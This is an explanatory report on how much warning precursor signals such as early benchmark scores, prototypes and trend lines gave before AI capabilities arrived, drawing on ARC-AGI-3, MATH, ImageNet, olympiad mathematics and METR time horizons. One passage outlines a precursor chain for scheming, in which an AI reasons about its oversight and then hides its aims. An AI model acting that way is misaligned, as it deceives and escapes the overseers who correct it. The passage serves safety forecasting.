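# How much lead time precursor signals have given before new AI capabilities arrived

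## What counts as a precursor, an arrival and a lead time?

AI systems usually show signs of a new ability before they have it dependably. For example, a model that used to fail a test gets one question right, or a research group builds a system that manages the task under easy conditions. The lead time is the time between such a sign and the dependable ability. It matters to AI companies and governments because safeguards and laws take months or years to prepare. How much lead time past capabilities gave depends partly on what happened and partly on which sign counts as the start and what level of skill counts as the end.

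Most of the evidence concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. Developers build them in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Researchers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Many results first appear as preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them.

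A precursor is a measurable sign that a capability may be coming, available before the capability is dependable. Arrival is the date on which the capability meets a stated threshold, and lead time is the time between the precursor and arrival. Usable lead time is shorter because it excludes the delay before people notice the precursor, publish it and believe it. Suppose a model first shows a skill in January, its developer reports it in April, and the skill becomes dependable in June. The lead time is five months, but outsiders had two months' warning. If the capability does not arrive, the precursor was a false alarm.

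### Five kinds of precursor, and five places to stop the clock

The crudest precursor is the first non-zero score by any model on a benchmark. It is public and easy to obtain, but a few lucky answers can produce it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which presents a benchmark of visual puzzles, advises against reading much into accuracies below 5%, which it attributes to noise or incidental pattern matches.

A published prototype is better evidence, since researchers have made the capability work at least once, though often with a lot of manual help. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, began this way. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, traced it from outside experiments on GPT-3 to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in preview in September 2024, about two years after the technique was discovered.

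Another kind of precursor is a component skill, which the full capability requires. A model that can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game can't plan a winning route through it, so progress on working out rules is a sign worth watching. Measurements taken during training may come even earlier. The best known is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage (lower is better). Outsiders seldom see these figures, so the developer may have plenty of notice that nobody else gets. The last kind of precursor is a trend line, which is a projection rather than an event. Somebody plots past results, such as ECI scores against release dates, and extends the line to the level of interest.

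Arrival can be defined just as loosely. It could be the first success on any task, success on half of the tasks, expert-level performance, dependable success, or the day the public can use the system. "Dependable" often means 80% success, though 99% would be more appropriate for some work. For this reason, the time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can finish, has a 50% and an 80% version. A model may not reach these thresholds in the order listed. A company can sell a model that still fails at much of what customers want it to do, and a model can match a typical expert on average while failing badly on one task in five.

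### ARC-AGI-3 as a worked example

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It consists of turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

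If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a* moves, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap slightly above the human mark. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more than early ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). On 1 June Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, about four times the previous one (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

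GPT-6 Astra followed six weeks later. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, using the adapted setup, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (18 November 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* the same month.

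Taking the launch scores of 25 March as the precursor, the lead times come out like this:

| Threshold for arrival | Setup | Date reached | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score above zero | Standard | 25 March 2026 | None |
| Score above 1% | Standard | 1 June 2026 | 68 days |
| Score above 50% | Standard | 3 September 2026 | 162 days |
| Human baseline | Adapted | 3 September 2026 | 162 days |
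| Perfect score | Adapted | By 18 November 2026 | At most 238 days |
| Score of 80% | Standard | Not by early December 2026 | Over eight months |
| Human baseline | Standard | Not by early December 2026 | Over eight months |

Defining arrival as public availability adds only a little to the lead time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on 3 September and for paying subscribers over the following days. If arrival requires a system that anyone can download and run offline at the human baseline, it hadn't happened by 4 December, when the foundation published the results of its open-source competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winning entry scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described another offline system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Both systems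 were built for the contest, unlike a general model that plays the games without preparation.

Hardly anyone could have used the full 162 days. The spring scores were flat, and someone sensibly applying the earlier benchmark's 5% rule of thumb would have dismissed them all, including the 1.5%. Someone who took Opus 4.8's result seriously anyway had 94 days until GPT-6 Astra, while someone who waited for Opus 5's 30.2% had 41 days.

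The starting date is also somewhat arbitrary. On 25 March the foundation began official testing on the full benchmark, which isn't the same as models first showing some sign of the skill. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark series, dates a preview version to July 2025. Counting from then gives a lead time of about fourteen months to the human baseline on the adapted setup, though what the models could do is the same whichever date is used.

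The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move, and software condenses the older history when the record grows too long. Adapting the setup is a form of elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to draw out what a model can do. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the easier public games with the standard setup and 38.3% with the adapted one.

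ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers it fair to use settings that a provider offers to all its customers, but not setups designed around the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems about right, and on that view the September date is a real arrival. The standard result still matters, because the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage without the extra memory.

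Custom setups can provide useful precursors, though. At launch, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a setup that researchers had built using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the setup. So there was already evidence in March that a frontier model could perceive and play at least some of these games with the right scaffolding. That evidence was arguably a better precursor than the headline score of half a percent.

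"Half of the tasks" is also hard to measure, because the score is not a success rate. ARC Prize caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels that the model finished, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% means it finished at least that share. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model finished few levels. A model that finished every level in twice the human number of moves would score 25%, so Opus 5's 30.2% could mean that it finished nearly all the levels inefficiently or less than a weighted third of them efficiently. The second is more likely, because ARC Prize found that frontier models play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped the rules. But the score alone doesn't show whether Opus 5 had passed the halfway mark in July.

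The arrival date also depends on which human is the baseline. ARC Prize uses the median number of moves among people who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. If the average tester is the standard, GPT-6 Astra passed it in September with 62.7%, even without the extra memory. That comparison is rough, because the estimate came with results on the public games and Astra's score is from the harder private ones. By the official baseline, no model had passed on the standard setup by early December.

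### The trouble with looking back from successes

ARC-AGI-3 is a convenient example because models solved it. Choosing examples this way is a problem for any study of lead times that starts from capabilities known to have arrived and then searches the earlier record for signs of them, because it will nearly always find some. Suppose ten capabilities each arrived a year after a first non-zero score, while ninety other first non-zero scores were never followed by the capability. A study of only the ten arrivals would find that the signal had a perfect record and a lead time of one year, but someone looking at a new first score should expect the capability to follow only one time in ten.

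The May 2025 scores in *ARC-AGI-2* show how hard it can be to recognize a precursor at the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. A program-search entry from a 2020 contest scored 1.6%, more than o1-pro and Claude 3.7, which scored 0.9% each. Both o3 and the 2020 entry were below the 5% threshold, and there was no way to tell from the scores alone which was a precursor and which was noise. In hindsight, o3's score can look like the first sign and the older program's like noise, because Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on the same benchmark by July 2026.

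To count false alarms properly, a study has to list the signals first, then follow all of them forward to a set deadline. A prototype from last year that has led to nothing may be a false alarm or may just be early. Without a deadline, a study could label every such case "pending" and never find a false alarm.

### Signs that a capability can't do without

One way to reduce false alarms is to define precursors more strictly. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) defines a "precursory capability" as a "but for" skill, meaning a simpler skill without which the later action is impossible. Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to settle what developers should tell governments before release. They took the idea of precursory capabilities from event-tree analysis in nuclear safety.

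Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools and knowledge of locks. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. These skills form a causal chain. Some are close to the crime, while others, like hand-eye coordination, are so general that they are of little use in predicting it. Pistillo and Stix sketched a similar chain for scheming, meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. The system first reasons about itself, then reasons that others oversee it, and eventually hides its aims under strong oversight. They contrast this with the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, which are levels of ability that need not cause one another.

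A merely correlated sign has no such link. ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in its series, was meant to measure reasoning about new problems. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, noted that basic brute-force program search could have reached 49% as early as 2020. Scores could therefore rise with or without better reasoning.

If a skill really is necessary for a capability and a model lacks it, the capability hasn't arrived. A low score on a test that only correlates with the capability is much weaker evidence of that. Having a necessary skill doesn't show that the capability is close, since other skills may be missing. For example, most people have the coordination for burglary but never learn to pick a lock. The definition also doesn't specify how long the interval is. A model could gain the last missing skill years after the one before it, or in the same training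 run.

It is also hard to know which skills are necessary. Pistillo (2025) suggested in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that a full list of precursory capabilities could serve as a "best-guess forecasting tool". He acknowledged that capabilities may emerge too fast for anyone to keep the list current, and that experts may never agree on what belongs there. He proposed starting with the parts they do agree on, but agreed steps can be wrong too. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that a model might solve a game and still need far more moves than a person. Frontier models mostly skipped that stage, so a forecaster who had listed it as a necessary step would have been wrong to wait for it.

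## How long did benchmarks take to go from first signal to solved?

Benchmarks supply most of the evidence on lead times, because they have publication dates and researchers keep running new models on them. Since 2018, language models have reached human-level scores on most well-known tests within about four years of the test's publication, and sometimes in under a year. Computers took decades to get from beginner to champion in chess and Go. These figures are not a reliable guide to how much notice people will get of the next capability, because researchers choose how hard to make a test, and the tests people remember are mostly ones that models went on to solve.

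### Eight benchmarks with dates

ImageNet is the oldest of the eight benchmarks. In its yearly contest, which began in 2010, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, puts skilled human performance at a 5.1% error rate, based on the better of two people who had practised on the categories.

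MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they had exam results and an educated guess where they didn't. MATH has 12,500 problems from school competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 of them to six university students. One of the students, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, got 18 right, and another, who didn't like mathematics, got 8.

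GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts answered each one correctly and most non-experts got it wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). On the wider GPQA set, skilled non-experts averaged 34% even with more than half an hour of web access. PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70% on the Diamond questions, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

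In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs bugs in real software, and automatic tests check the repairs. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the visual-puzzle predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. In the table, "by" means that a score was already past the threshold on that date, so models may have crossed it earlier.

| Benchmark | Released | Early frontier score | Passed 50% | Passed 90% or the human baseline | Time from release |
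|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 71.8% | 2010 | 2015 (human) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | December 2024 | December 2025 (90%) | 73 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | By December 2021 | December 2023 (both) | 39 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | June 2022 | By September 2024 (both) | At most 42 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | By May 2024 | September 2024 (human) | 10 months |
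| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 34.2% | By July 2025 | Ceiling unclear | Unclear |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | By November 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Over 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% | By July 2026 | By July 2026 (90%) | At most 16 months |

Two earlier language benchmarks were solved about as quickly as GPQA Diamond. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in the MMLU paper that top models beat the human score on GLUE within a year of its release in 2018. Models essentially reached human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, after about a year.

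Some of the dates depend on how many answers a model gives per problem. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported that Google's Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 50.3%, because correct answers tend to match while wrong ones vary. *Gemini* (2023) reported one-answer scores of 53.2% for Gemini Ultra and 52.9% for GPT-4. So models took 15 months to reach 50% on MATH using the most common answer, and perhaps as long as 33 months using a single answer.

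The date when MMLU was solved is similarly ambiguous. Gopher, a model from late 2021, scored 60.0% on Hendrycks and colleagues' leaderboard. Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% in December 2023, but with 32 sampled answers per question. With a single answer, o1-preview scored 92.3% in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). For Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark paper by Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2%. Claude had tools for that result, so the rise somewhat overstates the improvement in the models alone.

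The starting date matters even more for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize recorded 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90%. People had five years' notice of the 50% mark counting from the benchmark's publication, but only about seven months counting from GPT-4o's release. For most of those five years, frontier models' scores were no help in predicting when the rise would come.

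GPQA Diamond has a similar problem. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report as saying that scores rose from 33% to 70% within 15 months. This period is longer than the ten months in the table, probably because the report counted from the release of an older model, which researchers tested after the benchmark came out.

### How the design of a test sets the interval

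The arrival date also depends on which person the models are compared with. Minerva had passed the student who scored 40% on MATH by June 2022, 15 months after the benchmark's release. The first score clearly above the olympiad medallist's, using one answer per question, was o1's 94.8% in September 2024. Both people took the same 20 questions, but choosing the medallist as the standard instead of the student adds more than two years to the lead time.

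A fixed mark like 90% avoids this, but it can be very close to the highest score a test allows, because some questions have wrong answer keys or no clear answer. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted curves to the record scores on five benchmarks and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. These estimates are rough, since each curve had only seven to ten points and the one for a coding benchmark levelled off at an impossible 104%. Still, they help explain why progress can be slow near the end. OpenAI's o1 beat the human experts on GPQA Diamond after ten months with 77.3%, but after twenty months Gemini 2.5 Pro was still at 86.4%, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

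How quickly scores climb between the two ends depends on the spread of difficulty within the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the slope. When *C* equals *D*, the score is 50%. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard has a steep slope, so models quickly go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year.

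Raising a benchmark score from 10% to 90% requires a capability gain of 4.39/*α*. At 0.55 units a year, that takes two years if *α* is 4 and one year if *α* is 8. AI improves at the same rate in both cases, so a shorter interval on one benchmark than on another doesn't necessarily mean that the skill it tests was easier to acquire.

The curve also gives a rough estimate of how much warning an early score provides. With *α* at 4, the best models take about nine months to go from 1% to 5% and another 16 months to reach 50%. Trusting a score of 1% instead of waiting for 5% therefore increases the warning before models reach 50% from about 16 months to 25.

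All this assumes that a single number captures capability and that it grows steadily, which fails for cases like ARC-AGI-1. Benchmarks also can't show progress among the weakest models because, as Epoch AI pointed out, a really bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Ho and colleagues thought their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would mean that hard new tests tend to look further from solved than they are.

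### Decades for board games, three years for photographs

The best record of long lead times before 2020 comes from AI Impacts, which estimated how long AI took to go from a weak human level to the best human level in various tasks.

| Task | Weak human level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
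| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 20 to 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It covers the period from when a machine played at about a beginner's rating to when the program Rybka's rating passed the highest human one. The machine's rating comes from a diagram in a 1999 book, and AI Impacts couldn't find the data behind it. Many people would end the period in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which would still leave a gap of 40 years. AI Impacts didn't use that date because winning one match doesn't show that the machine was the stronger player overall.

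*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses informed guesses about early programs because they didn't play in rated tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its dates mostly from Wikipedia. The StarCraft estimate comes from Korzekwa (2020). The starting dates could be off by years without changing the overall pattern much.

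A long interval can also start well above beginner level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers systems that detect an eye disease from photographs. These systems started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it, so a model that looks nearly as good as the experts may not match them soon.

The ImageNet estimate uses a weak standard that AI Impacts made up for the purpose. Five people tried the task, and their median accuracy was 81%. The neural network AlexNet passed that in 2012, and another network beat the practised human in 2015. Earlier contest results gave little sign that AlexNet was coming. Every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images in both 2010 and 2011, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, or 15.3% in the variant that won. However, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*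 concluded that this jump did not exceed ten years' progress at the earlier rate. For anyone worried about human-level image recognition, AlexNet was probably the signal to act on, and it came three years before the 2015 result.

On MMLU, crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. GPT-3 already exceeded that when the benchmark came out, and Gemini Ultra passed the expert estimate 39 months later. On MATH, models went from the reluctant student's 40% to the medallist's 90% in at most 27 months. The intervals for these language benchmarks are close to ImageNet's and very different from those for chess or Go.

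Part of the difference comes from the human standards AI had to beat. The chess standard is the world champion, the best of many millions of players, while the ImageNet standard is the better of two annotators. AI would have taken longer to beat the best image labeller in the world. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between three years and forty-nine, but it means the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

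### Surveys of many benchmarks

A few famous cases can't show what is typical. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gathered results on 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. The rest had results from too few dates to show much about how scores changed over time.

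They also sorted 1,079 score histories by shape, each with at least five record results over at least a year. In 460 cases the record rose fairly steadily. In 378 it got close to its final level early and then levelled off. The remaining 241, more than a fifth, stayed nearly flat until a late burst. ARC-AGI-1 also had a late burst, so it was not the only benchmark to follow this pattern. Scores that level off early may mean that models solved the test, that progress stalled or that researchers lost interest, and sorting by shape doesn't distinguish these.

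*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks to see whether each could still separate the five best models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. This definition doesn't depend on human performance, because a benchmark on which all the models outperform people is still useful if the models' scores differ.

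Their index starts with the best score, *s*₁, the fifth-best, *s*₅, and the number of questions, *n*. The expected noise in the gap between the two scores is

*SE* = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

Akhtar and colleagues replaced *n* in the usual standard error formula with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. They divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by this standard error to get *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*SE*, and defined the saturation index as e^(−*R*²). If the top five models tie, the index is 1. If they score between 90% and 92% on a test with 10,000 questions, the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth model scores 80% instead, the index drops to about 0.002.

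By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The rise with age was not statistically significant on its own, though age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis. The younger group matters more for lead times, because its saturated benchmarks had stopped separating the top models within two years of release.

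Models had not necessarily solved those benchmarks, because the formula gives the same index for top scores of 8% to 10% as for scores of 90% to 92%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores, and call this stagnation from which a benchmark may recover. Their count also depends on using the square root of the number of questions. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks ranked similarly (correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking therefore seems fairly robust, but "nearly half" should be taken as a rough figure.

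### Which way the record is biased

Researchers usually build a benchmark because models have become too good at the last one, which is why SuperGLUE followed GLUE with more difficult tasks. The new test has to be hard enough that current models do badly, but a test on which every model scores zero for ten years is of little use, so researchers aim a little beyond current models. How long models take to solve the test depends largely on how far beyond they aimed. A dangerous capability that nobody has designed a test around could be much nearer or much further away.

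Developers' choices about what to report add to the problem. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. They found that companies tend to report a benchmark less often once their models do well on it. By about August 2025, 27 of the 52 had a top score of at least 80%. The sample covers only tests that large companies chose to report, so it leaves out the many in Ott and colleagues' data that never came into wide use.

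Of the 25 benchmarks still below 80%, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Deveci and Ataman took this as a sign of rapid saturation, since only two of the unsolved tests were older. That is a reasonable interpretation for the older tests, but it is weakly supported for the recent ones, which models had hardly had time to solve. Deveci and Ataman also stated that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the eight unsolved ones from 2024.

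The same cut-off makes recent solved cases look fast. A benchmark from January 2025 can count as solved by December 2026 only if it took less than two years. If it takes four years, it won't join the solved cases until 2029. Averaging only the solved benchmarks will therefore understate the typical interval, especially for the newest tests. A fairer average would count Humanity's Last Exam as "over 22 months so far" instead of leaving it out.

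Leaked test questions can also make a capability appear to arrive earlier than it did, because a model that saw the answers in training can score well without having the skill. Deveci and Ataman noted that it is generally unclear how much of a benchmark's saturation comes from leakage and how much from better models. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks, 40 of which had documented quality problems, a category that includes both leakage and wrong answers. They found no sign that keeping test questions private prevented saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be conclusive.

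Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct repairs, which lowers scores. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had seen of the benchmark's software projects, which raises them. It therefore isn't clear what a score of 90% would mean. *Gemini 2.5* reported 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with multiple attempts allowed. The increase probably reflects a real improvement, but some of it may come from familiarity with the projects.

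### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a useful check because test answers leaking into training data can't explain the later results. Olympiad organisers set new problems every year, and no training data contained the proof of an open conjecture.

| Milestone | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| MATH released, best model at 6.9% | March 2021 | |
| Silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2024 | 40 months |
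| Gold-medal score | July 2025 | 12 months |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 10 months |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 6 months |

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models scored poorly on MATH and did even worse if they wrote out a solution before giving the answer. People solve hard problems largely by working on paper, so the models lacked a component skill, and the researchers expected that progress would require new algorithms as well as larger models. A year later, Minerva's scores showed that models could get useful results from written solutions. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US math olympiad, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%.

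By then a specialised system had already done well at the olympiad itself. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of six in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The second system also needed much less help, so the year between the two results understates the change.

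In the summer of 2025, the best evidence of what was coming came from special models at two companies rather than from the models most people were using. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a set of olympiad-style proof problems, with answers graded by human experts. On the advanced half, the gold-medal version of Google's Deep Think scored 65.7% in August 2025. A related version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, scored 37.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6%, and no other company's model in the test reached 25%. In July, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased experimental model solved five of that year's six olympiad problems, enough for gold.

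The next two results were in research mathematics. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

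Scores on school problems preceded the real capability by five years and eight months, while gold at the olympiad preceded the Riemann proof by only 16 months. The steadily falling intervals are weak evidence that lead times are shrinking, because the intervals depend on which milestones are listed, and the list was drawn up in hindsight. Adding more of 2026's AI proofs, for example, would make the last gaps even shorter.

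The milestones also didn't come in order of difficulty. The silver-medal olympiad result came two months before o1 scored 94.8% on the school problems. In August 2025 the gold-medal model was still losing about a third of the marks on advanced olympiad-style proofs, and nine months later another company's model settled a question that had been open for eighty years. A company can make many attempts at an open problem and needs only one to work, so a famous result can arrive before models are reliable on much easier problems.

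## How long does it take to get from occasional to dependable success?

On software tasks, AI systems have taken roughly a year to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding 80% of the time. Nobody has measured how long it takes to reach 99%, but based on a simple model of how AI systems fail, the estimate is about three and a half years at the pace of 2025 and a little under two years at the pace of late 2026. It takes longer when a person has to judge the quality of the work, or when a mistake can injure someone.

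### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, so one scale can cover both questions that take seconds and programming jobs that take a day.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or uses a researcher's estimate if there are no reliable times. AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, then try each task several times, and METR scores each try as a pass or a fail.

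METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. In a note on its statistics from March 2026, METR gave a formula that simplifies to

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

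The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. METR's testers come to each task cold, as a freelancer would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks are also self-contained and a program can score them, while most human projects that last months require collaboration (METR, 2026). METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

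### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is *R* times as long as its 80% horizon. A task that it does half the time is then *R* times too long for it to do 80% of the time. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, it reaches that length after log₂(*R*) doublings, so

lag = log₂(*R*) × doubling time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The first is about four times the second, or two doublings. METR estimated in 2025 that horizons double every seven months, which puts the lag between 50% and 80% success at about 14 months. This calculation comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). With a November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the lag is about seven months.

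The ratio has not stayed at 4, though. The GPT-5 figures below are METR's, as reported in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is calculated from adjustments in METR's March note.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Doublings | Lag at 7 months | Lag at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 2.0 | 14 months | 7 months |
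| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 2.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | About 10 | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |

If the ratio for Opus 4.6 is right, faster doubling has shortened the wait between occasional and dependable success only slightly, from 14 months (a ratio of 4 with the old doubling time) to 12 months (a ratio of 10 with the new one).

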